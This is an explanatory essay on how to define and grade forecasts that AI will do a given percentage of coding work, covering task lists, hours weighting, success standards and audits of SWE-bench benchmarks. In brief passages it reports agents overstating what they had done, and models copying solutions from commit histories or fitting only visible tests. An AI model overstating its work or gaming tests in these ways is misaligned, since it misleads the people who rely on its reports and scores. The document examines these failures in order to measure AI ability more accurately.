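# Forecasting AI coding ability: are "95 percent" and "99 percent of coding tasks" by a given date meaningful targets?

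## What does "95 percent of coding tasks by a given date" claim?

Forecasts about AI and programming often give a percentage and a date. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Other forecasts use 95 or 99 percent instead of 90, and "coding tasks" or "software engineering" instead of code. Each of these terms covers a different amount of work.

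### What software engineers do

Writing code is a smaller part of a software engineer's job than outsiders tend to assume. An engineer first works out what users need and writes it down as a specification, then designs the parts of the system and how they fit together. Once there is code, the engineer finds the causes of faults (debugging), writes small programs that check whether the main one behaves properly (tests), and reads colleagues' proposed changes before they go in (code review). Someone then has to put the software where users can reach it (deployment) and maintain it, often for years. IEEE's *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)*, a standard guide to the profession, divides the field into 18 areas, and writing code falls within one of them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook entry *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* says of developers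 that writing code "is not their primary responsibility", since it assigns most of that work to a separate occupation, computer programmers. At many software companies, the same person does both jobs.

The share of a developer's week spent on coding depends on how coding is defined. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities. Coding took about 11 percent of the week, slightly less than meetings and communication at 12 percent. Debugging took 9 percent, system design 6 and code review 5. These hours are self-reported and come from one company, and only 8 percent of the developers invited replied, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which compares several such studies, cites more than 60 percent when coding is defined broadly to include debugging and refactoring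 (tidying code without changing what it does). So "95 percent of coding" could mean 95 percent of about a tenth of the job or 95 percent of well over half of it.

### Coding agents and benchmarks

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent, Codex, works. The user's request goes into a prompt, the text that the model receives, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software around the model runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a message with no tool request, which ends the loop.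 The work may still be wrong at that point, so a person or a test has to check it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. An early one, HumanEval, consists of 164 small Python programming problems. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) describes an old test in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot produced valid code for HumanEval problems in 91.5 percent of cases and fully correct code in 28.7 percent. Either figure could truthfully be quoted as Copilot's success rate, depending on whether success means valid code or fully correct code.

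Agents have improved a lot since then. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the evaluation nonprofit METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research and development are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months on METR's original measure. The article also reports that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding, and that METR's staff found no use for any of the new evaluations that models designed.

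### The five parts of a percentage forecast

Any forecast of the form "X percent of coding by date Y" has five parts, whether or not the forecaster spells them out.

- The task domain is the full set of tasks that the percentage refers to. People disagree about its edges even in friendly conversation. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Amodei in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* in February 2026, Patel suggested that writing long memos about a grand vision was part of an engineer's job. Amodei replied that such memos were the company's job, though design documents did belong to the engineer's.
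- The weighting is the rule for counting tasks: each equally, by the human hours they take, or by their value. Suppose a team has 90 tasks of one hour and 10 tasks of forty hours. An agent that completes all the short ones and half of the long ones has done 95 percent of the tasks, but only 290 of the 490 hours of work, or 59 percent.
- The success criterion is the test a piece of work must pass to count as done. Passing automated tests is one option. Another is acceptance by a maintainer, the person responsible for a body of code.
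- The percentage is the coverage: the share of the task domain that an AI system completes to that standard. It is easy to mix up with the forecaster's confidence. In the Patel interview Amodei also used the figures 95 and 99 percent, but there they expressed how sure he was that very powerful AI would arrive within ten years.
- The date needs an event to go with it. A lab may have a model that meets the target months before anyone outside can use it, and companies may take longer still to put it to work.

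Forecasters also tend to leave out conditions that could change whether their forecast counts as correct, such as which AI system they mean and how much it can cost to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components, and uses "scaffolding" for extra software that helps a model with particular tasks. The same model may do well with one scaffold and badly with another. If an agent can finish a task only after a thousand attempts, at ten times an engineer's wage, people could reasonably disagree about whether to count the task.

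Amodei's March 2025 prediction included a condition about human help. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* reproduces the full wording, which adds that the programmer still has to specify the conditions, the overall app and the overall design. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) quotes a Business Insider version that ends before that sentence. Readers of the shorter version could reasonably picture AI working alone, although the full wording describes something closer to a person directing an AI that writes the code.

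### What AI can do and what people use it for

The forecast does not specify whether it concerns capability or use, and this omission probably causes the most trouble. Capability is what an AI system would achieve if given the task, while use depends on which tasks people actually give it. Amodei treats these as two separate, steep curves, with AI spreading through the economy more slowly than the models improve. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An individual developer can start using it immediately, but a large enterprise has to take it through legal review and security checks and then roll it out to thousands of people. Patel was not persuaded, and called slow diffusion an excuse people use when a model can't do something. Patel argued that an AI should be easier to bring on board than a new employee because it can read a company's whole message archive in minutes.

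Amodei would attribute the same low usage figure mostly to procurement and habit, while Patel would take it as a sign that the models still lack something. The available evidence on use doesn't settle this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, found that developers working on production-grade enterprise software usually gave agents only small, well-bounded tasks. One participant put the running time of such tasks at "few dozen seconds to a minute", but agents can run for much longer, through the hundreds of tool calls that Bolin describes. The developers might be too cautious, or agents might still cope badly with real company codebases.

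There are also several measures of how much developers use AI. Stack Overflow (2025), the question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 47 percent of developers in its main survey used AI tools daily, as did 50 percent in a later, shorter survey. Google's 2025 DORA report, as cited in *Knowledge Activation*, put adoption at 90 percent of developers, with a median of two hours a day spent working with the tools. That 90 percent measures something different from Amodei's 90 percent, although both are figures for "AI in coding".

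Use also doesn't always lag behind capability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that staff at an AI company may use its models as much as possible to learn how to work with them and to try out their own product. That raises the share of code that AI writes even if the models haven't improved.

### Amodei's five levels

In the February 2026 interview Amodei complained that people had repeatedly misunderstood his predictions about code, and laid out a spectrum to separate them:

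1. Models write 90 percent of the code.
2. Models write 100 percent of the code.
3. Models do 90 percent of end-to-end software engineering tasks, including compiling, setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
4. Models do 100 percent of today's software engineering tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent.

The first two levels are about code share, the fraction of lines that AI writes. The third and fourth are about tasks, and the fifth is about jobs. Amodei did not specify how to weight the tasks or what counts as success on them. The weighting doesn't matter at 100 percent, because AI would do every task, but it makes a large difference at 90 percent.

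Amodei called the first level "a very weak criterion". One reason, which Patel had just given, is that compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) already write all the lines that computers run, and engineers still have plenty to do. Another is that the work AI doesn't do limits how much output can rise, even when AI writes every line. Suppose coding takes 11 percent of an engineer's week, as in the Microsoft survey, and AI cuts that to nothing while everything else stays the same. The same work then takes 89 percent of the time, so output rises by about 12 percent (1/0.89 ≈ 1.12). If coding in the broad sense takes 60 percent of the week, output rises to 2.5 times its old level (1/0.4).

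Anthropic's numbers at the time fit the modest end of that range. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, put the AI-generated share of the company's code at "pretty much 100%". A few weeks later Amodei estimated the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20 percent. Redwood Research had guessed that even a 90 percent code share would make engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. Both speed-up figures are estimates, not measurements, one from an interested party and the other from an outside group. Under either estimate, AI can write nearly all the code while productivity rises much less.

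People confuse the levels partly because "90 percent" occurs at three of the five, and partly because they use "coding" in everyday speech for the whole occupation. Articles also report claims from different levels together. The Fortune article with Cherny's figure, a level-two claim about one company, also includes Amodei's forecast at Davos that AI might handle most or all of software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, a level-three or level-four claim about an industry. *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'* (Munis, 2026), published in Fortune the following month, has a headline about software engineers going "extinct" this year, but its opening is about the job title disappearing, which can happen while the people who held it keep working under another title.

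Amodei called the first level and the last "worlds apart". Even the fourth level need not lead to the fifth, because it covers today's tasks and engineers could move on to new, higher-level work such as managing agents. So someone could expect models to do every current task and still accept the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection that the number of software developers in the United States, about 1.7 million in 2025, will grow by 10 percent by 2035. Amodei expects demand for engineers to fall eventually, but as a separate, later step.

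### One sentence, three outcomes

In this example, three people grade the claim "AI will do 95 percent of coding by the end of 2027" on 31 December 2027. The figures below are invented.

| Reading | What the grader looks at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Code share | Lines that large software companies added to their products in December 2027 | AI wrote 97 percent: true |
| Capability, weighted by hours | A random sample of engineers' tasks, which the best public agent attempts without help and maintainers then judge | The agent completes 59 percent of the hours: false |
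| Use, counting each task equally | All tasks of professional engineers worldwide that AI carried out with no intervention, meaning no correction or added instruction from a person | Nobody kept records: no answer |

None of the three graders has made a mistake. The second could reach the opposite result from the same data by counting each task equally. If the sample has the same mix as the team's 90 short tasks and 10 long ones, this gives exactly 95 percent, and the forecast comes true. The third might wait years for records of interventions at banks, hospitals and car makers, and by then the agents would have changed.

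The sentence lacks resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. When Redwood Research graded Amodei's March 2025 prediction, it had to write its own rules afterward. It applied the prediction to Anthropic alone and counted mainly code merged into shared codebases. It left out code that models generate during their own training, and probably also scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Those choices are sensible, and the prediction failed under them, but Amodei maintained that it had come true at Anthropic and at some of its customers.

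## Which tasks belong to the domain, and how should they be counted?

Anyone grading Amodei's prediction has to choose which code to count, but can then count it in lines. A forecast about tasks needs a list of tasks, and the profession has no agreed list. Two engineers with the same job title may share few duties, and much of their daily work, such as answering a colleague's question or noticing that a new feature will break an old one, never appears on any list of tasks. A forecaster therefore has to use a list made for another purpose.

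### Where a list could come from

The obvious source of coding tasks is an issue tracker, a program such as Jira in which a team files each bug to fix or feature to build as a "ticket". Tickets describe real work, and a company can draw a random sample of them. But people write tickets as reminders for colleagues who already know the project, so a ticket may contain only a small part of the information needed to do the task. Teams often don't file tickets for meetings or code review. Most companies keep their trackers private, so outsiders mostly have to rely on open-source projects.

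Surveys of occupations cover more of the job. O*NET, a long-running American database, lists typical tasks for each occupation, including the ones that involve talking to people. But its entries are broad. "Analysing users' needs" could take an afternoon or a year, and nobody can give it to an agent and see whether it succeeds. Epoch AI, a research organisation, similarly divides AI research and development into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report on how its researchers use coding agents, sorts the agents' output into these categories. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown a lot, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction. A breakdown like this can't supply the tasks themselves, but it helps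 people notice which kinds of work a list is missing.

Benchmarks have the opposite strengths, since every task in them is ready to run and score. METR assembled 170 tasks and timed skilled people on them for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Such a list can include only tasks with a clear statement and a checkable answer, and a lot of engineering work has neither. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a November benchmark that tries to include some of this less clearly defined work. Xinping Lei and colleagues gave 11 models 101 assignments in a simulated software company, each with 26 simulated colleagues who held scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. Even the best models fully completed fewer than 8 percent. Real colleagues might be more or less helpful than simulated ones, so the exact figure may not apply to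 an actual office.

The last option is to use logs of the work that people give to agents. These contain huge numbers of real requests, but they omit all the work people kept for themselves. The requests also change quickly, so a task list drawn from January's logs would be quite different from one drawn from June's. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours' human work had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

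The choice of task list can greatly change the answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time on METR's benchmark with the same measure for work inside AI companies. The benchmark-based estimate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are uncertain, because Naam inferred the benchmark figures from a general index of model capability, and the companies may judge success differently from METR. But even if the ratios are several times too high, a forecast could come true on a benchmark years before it came true on the work engineers give their agents.

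### Counting by number, hours or value

Suppose a company defines the domain as the 1,000 tickets in its issue tracker. Of these, 950 take an engineer one hour each and 50 take 40 hours each. An AI that completes all the short tickets and none of the long ones has covered 95 percent of the tickets but 32 percent of the hours (950 of 2,950).

An AI that does all the short tickets would also have to do 47 of the 50 long ones to cover 95 percent of the hours, which is 99.7 percent of all tickets. To cover 99 percent of the hours, it would have to do all 50 long tickets, since each takes 1.4 percent of the total hours.

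Counting each ticket equally makes sense for some purposes. For example, a manager who wants to send new tickets straight to an agent needs to know what share of them it will complete. But someone who hears "95 percent of coding tasks" probably pictures 95 percent of engineers' labour, which requires weighting tasks by hours. Hours seem like the better default when a forecaster hasn't given a weighting.

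The hours counted should be those a person would need without AI, because an agent's running time is a poor measure of how much useful work it did. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If running time counted as work, AI would already be doing 85 percent of the labour there (5.7 of 6.7 workdays, including the researcher's own), regardless of how much of its output people threw away. The estimate also depends on who the person is. An engineer who wrote the code last month may fix in an hour what takes a newcomer a day. METR's timings come from people who were new to the code, so the same task would often count for fewer hours at the company that owns it.

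Weighting tasks by value is the most appealing option in principle and the hardest to carry out. A one-hour repair to a broken checkout page can be worth more than a 40-hour redesign that no customer wanted. But companies rarely know how much a given task earned them, and tasks depend on each other. If a product can't launch until ten tasks are done, all the revenue seems to come from whichever task is finished last.

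Spending is easier to measure than value, but AI changes prices. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the 950 short tickets account for $95,000 of the list's $295,000, the same 32 percent as before. If an AI then does each of them for a dollar, the company spends $950 on the short tickets and still spends $200,000 on the long ones, so the AI's low price reduces its share of spending to under half a percent. A forecast that weights tasks by spending therefore has to use prices from before the automation.

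Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers, as a public indicator, an hours-weighted estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude leads. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that the estimate rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Some of the underlying ratings come from Claude itself.

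Code share at the same company was far above 26 percent. Boris Cherny's January figure was close to 100 percent, and a later headline in The Next Web read *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. So Claude led less than 1 percent of the research and development at about the time it was writing most or all of Anthropic's code. The figures are consistent because a model that writes code under an engineer's direction isn't leading the task.

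### Is a long project one task or many?

In the ticket example, a 40-hour job counts as one task. The team could also have filed it as 40 one-hour tickets, and an AI that fails at the whole job might complete every ticket.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, suspects that a lot of large-scale software work can be divided into smaller pieces. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) is mainly about revising earlier numerical forecasts, but it also compares how easily jobs of different lengths can be divided. An hour of debugging one failing test is nearly impossible to divide because each step depends on the one before. A day's work, such as a simple browser game, is a bit easier to divide, but whoever writes the game's rules keeps having to change the graphics too. A month's work can be divided quite well, and a team may even benefit from writing down the pieces. People almost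 always divide projects that take several person-years.

Longer work is easier to split into parts. Most big software projects, in Cotra's phrase, might be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat", just as a school maths test with a hundred questions is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. If that were completely true, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Some agents would assign the pieces, others would do them, and all of them would keep good enough records that no single agent had to understand the whole project.

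Cotra doesn't think this will fully work. People on a project rely heavily on an intuitive sense of the whole, which their tickets don't capture. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that people without that sense could carry it out might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and very patient, so they could do far more documentation and task-tracking than any human team would tolerate. Cotra guesses that the approach could still work for a surprisingly large class of projects.

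Steve Newman, a software engineer who has founded several startups, had argued against this picture a few months earlier in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (Newman, 2025). He points out that an engineer who finishes one piece of a project also learns something about the rest of it, such as a trick for testing the code, or a small hint that adds up with twenty others until the engineer rethinks the whole approach. If a separate agent does the piece and then loses its memory, nobody learns any of this.

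Newman illustrates the difference with two projects. Three people took about four months to release the first version of Writely, which later became Google Docs. They could keep the entire system in their heads, and they fixed problems as they came up. Scalyr's product, which searched huge volumes of log data, took roughly 100 person-years. Fixing its faults one at a time would have been hopeless, so engineers had to look across many faults for a single change that would prevent a whole category. When Scalyr's largest customer left, the company spent months working out a new direction and then years carrying it out. Newman thinks the skills used to build Writely would have been utterly inadequate at Scalyr, and often a hindrance.

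Two projects from one person's career are thin evidence for a claim about all software. A language-model researcher commenting on Newman's essay replied that the average project in that field lasts three or four months and that even the major ones are easy to break into smaller parts. Cotra has some stronger evidence from agents that have already written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, all of which would take a person weeks or months. But Cotra also stresses that those jobs were very well specified. The C language has a published standard, so anyone building a compiler knows from the start what it has to do.

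Cotra and Newman may both be right about different parts of the domain. Splitting seems to work when the full specification exists before anyone starts. It works much less well when the requirements are in the heads of 26 colleagues, or when people only discover them along the way, as happened at Scalyr. Their disagreement probably depends mainly on how much software work is of each kind, which neither writer estimates.

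Forecasters who give a percentage also have to specify who splits long tasks into short ones. Suppose that engineers break each of the 50 long tickets into one-hour pieces and that the AI then completes all of them, so that it does all 2,950 of the original hours. If splitting takes a third as long as the work itself, which is Cotra's guess for a much bigger project, the engineers spend about 667 hours on it. The AI's coverage is then 2,950 of 3,617 hours, or 82 percent, up from 32 percent with no change to the model. Someone who counts only ticketed work would leave out the splitting and report 100 percent.

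### The work changes too

A forecaster could decide in 2026 which tasks to include and how to count them, but engineers may be doing different work by 2028, partly because of AI. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure for this reason.

When a kind of work gets cheaper, people ask for more of it. Suppose the team in the 1,000-ticket example adds 9,000 one-hour jobs that were never worth an engineer's time, such as charts that one person will look at once, and the AI does them all. The AI now does 99.5 percent of the tickets (9,950 of 10,000) and 83 percent of the hours (9,950 of 11,950), but the engineers still do the same 50 long jobs.

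There are already some signs of this growth. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although it notes that its supply of computing power had also grown. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. If a lawyer gets an agent to write a small program, that adds to the world's programming but not to the work of professional software engineers, and a forecast about "coding" could include it or leave it out.

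People also move to work that AI can't do yet, which lowers the percentage. If the engineers in the example spend their 950 freed hours on new 40-hour tickets, they finish about 24 more. The AI's share of hours then falls from 32 percent to 24 percent (950 of 3,900), even though the company is getting more done than before.

OpenAI expects this to happen in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of people's effort. Several teams there used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, which fits colleagues' reports that agents excel at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team has dropped the sessions to work on other improvements. Similarly, The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

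One way around the problem is to freeze the list of tasks. Amodei's fourth level does this by referring to *today's* software engineering tasks. But a frozen list gradually goes out of date, and an AI could do everything on it while engineers stay busy with other work. That seems acceptable for a forecast two or three years ahead, but over ten years the result might not mean much.

### Success on the tasks that people delegate

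Logs also include only the tasks people choose to give agents. The enterprise developers in the interview study mentioned earlier mostly gave agents small, well-bounded jobs, so a 90 percent success rate on those jobs doesn't mean that agents can do 90 percent of the developers' work.

A simple formula shows how much is missing. Let *d* be the share of tasks that people delegate, *s* the agents' success rate on those tasks, and *u* the success rate they would have on all the others. Then:

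coverage = *d* × *s* + (1 − *d*) × *u*

Logs are enough to measure *s*, but not *u*, because nobody asked an agent to try the other tasks. Measuring *d* also requires a record of the work that people did themselves. Suppose researchers delegate 40 percent of their tasks and agents succeed at 46 percent of those. Coverage could then be as low as 18 percent, if agents would fail at everything else, or as high as 78 percent, if they would succeed at all of it. Actual coverage is probably nearer the low end, since people tend to keep the tasks they expect an agent to get wrong. But they also keep tasks out of habit or because they enjoy them, so *u* isn't zero.

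OpenAI's measurements of its own researchers are the closest thing so far to a live coverage figure, and they measure *s*. For the September report, OpenAI took the tasks that people in its research organisation had given to coding agents between January and July and sorted them by the estimated time a person would need. An AI agent then judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcomes were unknown or uncertain, and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

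Excluding tasks with unclear outcomes can make the reported success rate quite inaccurate. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. Outcomes are presumably hardest to establish for vague tasks, so the measurement probably overrepresents well-defined work.

OpenAI found that success rates had generally risen at several levels of difficulty, but that people still did a lot of steering. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention, so the total number of successes in that group was more than double the number of unaided ones. Some of those interventions may have been researchers changing their minds rather than rescuing the agent, so the unaided count could slightly understate how often the agent could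 succeed alone.

The company published an update on 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), with a revised method and figures for success without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
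| Four to eight hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

Within seven months, the success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. This very fast improvement happened on real work, not on a benchmark that developers might have trained their models to do well on. Agents working alone still failed at more than half of the tasks in both groups, all of which researchers had thought worth delegating.

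Results also varied a lot by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at 25 percent of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Writing this software is much closer to what most people mean by coding than watching training runs is.

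OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March can't be attributed solely to better models. If researchers delegated only those two types of work, in equal numbers, overall success would be 52 percent. If experience then led them to assign four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68 percent without any change in the agents. Sorting tasks by estimated time doesn't remove this effect, because a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour coding task fall in the same group.

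Changes in what people delegate could also hide progress. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks than before. People who trust their agents more will presumably also try them on harder problems within each time group. If so, the agents improved by more than the table suggests. The published figures can't separate the two effects.

Anthropic's 26 percent is a share of all the company's AI research and development work, not only the tasks that people delegated. But its standard is looser than OpenAI's, because Claude can lead a task under human supervision without finishing all of it. OpenAI's list covers only delegated tasks, so to get a coverage figure, the company would also have to give its agents a random sample of the tasks that researchers kept for themselves.

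## What counts as completing a task, and can a benchmark score show it?

In OpenAI's figures, a task counted as completed if another AI agent judged that it was. A stricter judge would probably have passed less of the same work. People rarely specify a judge when they forecast that AI will "do" some percentage of coding, although the choice of judge can change the result by tens of percentage points.

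### Five standards of success

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to let an online shop's customers download their invoices as PDF files. Somebody could call the task complete at any of these five points, which run from the loosest standard to the strictest:

1. The code runs. A customer clicks the new button and gets a file, but the total on it could be wrong.
2. Automated tests pass. The shop's test programs create a few sample invoices and find the right totals.
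3. The change meets every requirement. The engineer also wanted each invoice in the customer's own language, and wanted to stop customers from opening each other's invoices, but nobody wrote a test for either.
4. A maintainer accepts the change. The code now has to be readable and follow the project's conventions as well as work.
5. The change still works months later, after other engineers have rewritten the code around it and the shop has started selling in a second currency.

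The order isn't perfect. A busy maintainer may accept a change that misses a requirement, and correct code can fail a badly written test.

Coding agents can run their own code and fix the errors they see, so the first standard now rules out very little. It mattered more for older tools such as GitHub Copilot. Most of Copilot's HumanEval answers were valid code but not fully correct.

Passing tests is much better evidence that a task is complete if the agent couldn't see the tests beforehand. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* describes an October 2026 study in which AI systems had to build agents for 25 tasks. Systems that scored above 90 on the visible examples averaged 9.9 on hidden tests. Some of that drop came from programs that failed to run, and some from solutions that fitted only the visible examples.

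Scores also drop a lot when agents must meet all the requirements instead of most of them. The payments company Stripe tested agents in November on connecting software to its payment system. Faisal reports that the average score was 78.1 percent, but only 29.4 percent of runs passed every required check. The average gives partial credit, which makes little sense for this kind of work because a shop can't launch a checkout page that charges cards correctly but loses the refunds.

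Requirements can also cover more than the code. *sudo L7* (2026) tests whether agents can act like staff engineers, who are senior enough to take responsibility for problems that aren't well defined. More than half of the criteria for passing concern something other than whether the code works. An agent can write working code and still fail because it didn't warn anyone about a risk or overstated what it had done. The strongest agents pass only about half of their attempts.

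The last standard has the least evidence behind it because applying it means waiting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that some changes in real projects show their value only weeks later, which a same-day test can't capture. In a September 2026 Agentic AI Foundation interview, Dex Horthy argues that agents working unattended still turn healthy codebases into unmaintainable ones. He bases this on a benchmark called SlopCodeBench and a failed experiment at the software company HumanLayer. The interview presents HumanLayer as a company built on this argument, so Horthy isn't neutral. His concern still seems reasonable, because crediting an agent for each change separately doesn't reward it for keeping the next change easy.

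### SWE-bench Verified

Most published coding scores use the second standard, and for about 18 months one of the most widely used came from SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of issues (bug reports and requests for changes) that contributors had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model is given the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a change that resolves it. Hidden tests then grade the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others pass on the old code and should keep passing. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

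The contributors who fixed the issues had already written these tests, but they wrote them to check one particular fix, so some tests rejected other correct fixes. Some issue texts were so vague that several readings made sense, and the tests covered just one. A few tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version.

OpenAI tried to fix this by having experienced software engineers review 1,699 of the problems. Three people checked each one independently, and 500 were kept. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced the result that August. The company wanted to track more reliably how well models could act autonomously, which its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, treats as a possible source of risk.

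According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the best models completed 40 to 52 percent of the issues in early 2025. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) By the second half of 2025, the top score was 74.9 percent. Over the next six months it rose only to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI began to question whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the problems.

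OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports on a review of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems, or about 82, even though all 138 had passed the earlier screening.

The most common fault, in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was tests that required one particular implementation. In one case the hidden tests loaded a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue text never mentioned, so a model that fixed the issue with a function of any other name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behavior that the issue text didn't describe. For example, one contributor had fixed three bugs in a single change to a mathematics library, but the benchmark's description covered only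 one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the problems or their solutions. The issues and fixes are public, and many AI companies train on public code. OpenAI first noticed when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that reviewers had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue text didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models' recall over up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix exactly from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem and its fix from the problem's ID alone.

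OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and encouraged other developers to do the same. It had some commercial reason to, since Anthropic's models had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history, according to METR. But anyone can check the examples, and Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

The audit leaves the size of the error unclear. OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 had trouble with, so 59.4 percent is far too high for the benchmark as a whole. METR had maintainers review patches (proposed fixes) that had failed the hidden tests on 27 issues, and they found a wrongly rejected patch on just one. That sample is small, and a patch can be wrong even when the test that rejected it is faulty. Faulty tests lower scores by failing good work, while contamination raises them by letting models pass tasks they couldn't otherwise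 do. An 80.9 percent score could therefore be higher or lower than the share of new issues of the same kind that a model can fix.

### SWE-bench Pro and its audit

In the same post, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. Its tasks also come from the history of real projects, but some of those projects are private. The public part has 731 tasks. The best score on the benchmark rose from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent in eight months.

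Later in 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents reviewed these more closely under human supervision, OpenAI judged 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the whole benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

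Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that required unstated details. But the engineers also often found tests that checked too little and could pass an incomplete fix. They named this the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks. These weak tests partly explain how models could pass 80 percent of the benchmark when 30 percent of its tasks were broken.

Others had independently reached similar conclusions. An outside tester who had gone through the whole set estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every past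 change.

Researchers still combine SWE-bench Pro tasks with tasks from other sources. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a November benchmark in which agents work with simulated users, appears to include 26 of them, judging by its percentages. GPT-6 Astra passed 80.8 percent, or 21 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 65.4 percent of the same tasks but none of the tasks it took from DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of original tasks. The samples are small, and the scoring counts a task that never ran as a failure, so the zero may overstate the difference. Still, a forecast of "65 percent on a hard coding benchmark" could have been right or badly wrong depending on the benchmark.

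No single successor has replaced SWE-bench Pro, and newer benchmarks built from existing projects have to deal with the same weakness. *WideSWE* (2026), which covers changes across several codebases, took its hidden tests from real fixes and found that some of them rejected correct solutions because they required, for example, a particular file location or the exact wording of an error message. It removed such requirements by hand. To address the weakness, OpenAI proposes that experienced developers write new tasks specifically for testing models, which costs more but avoids reusing tests written for another purpose.

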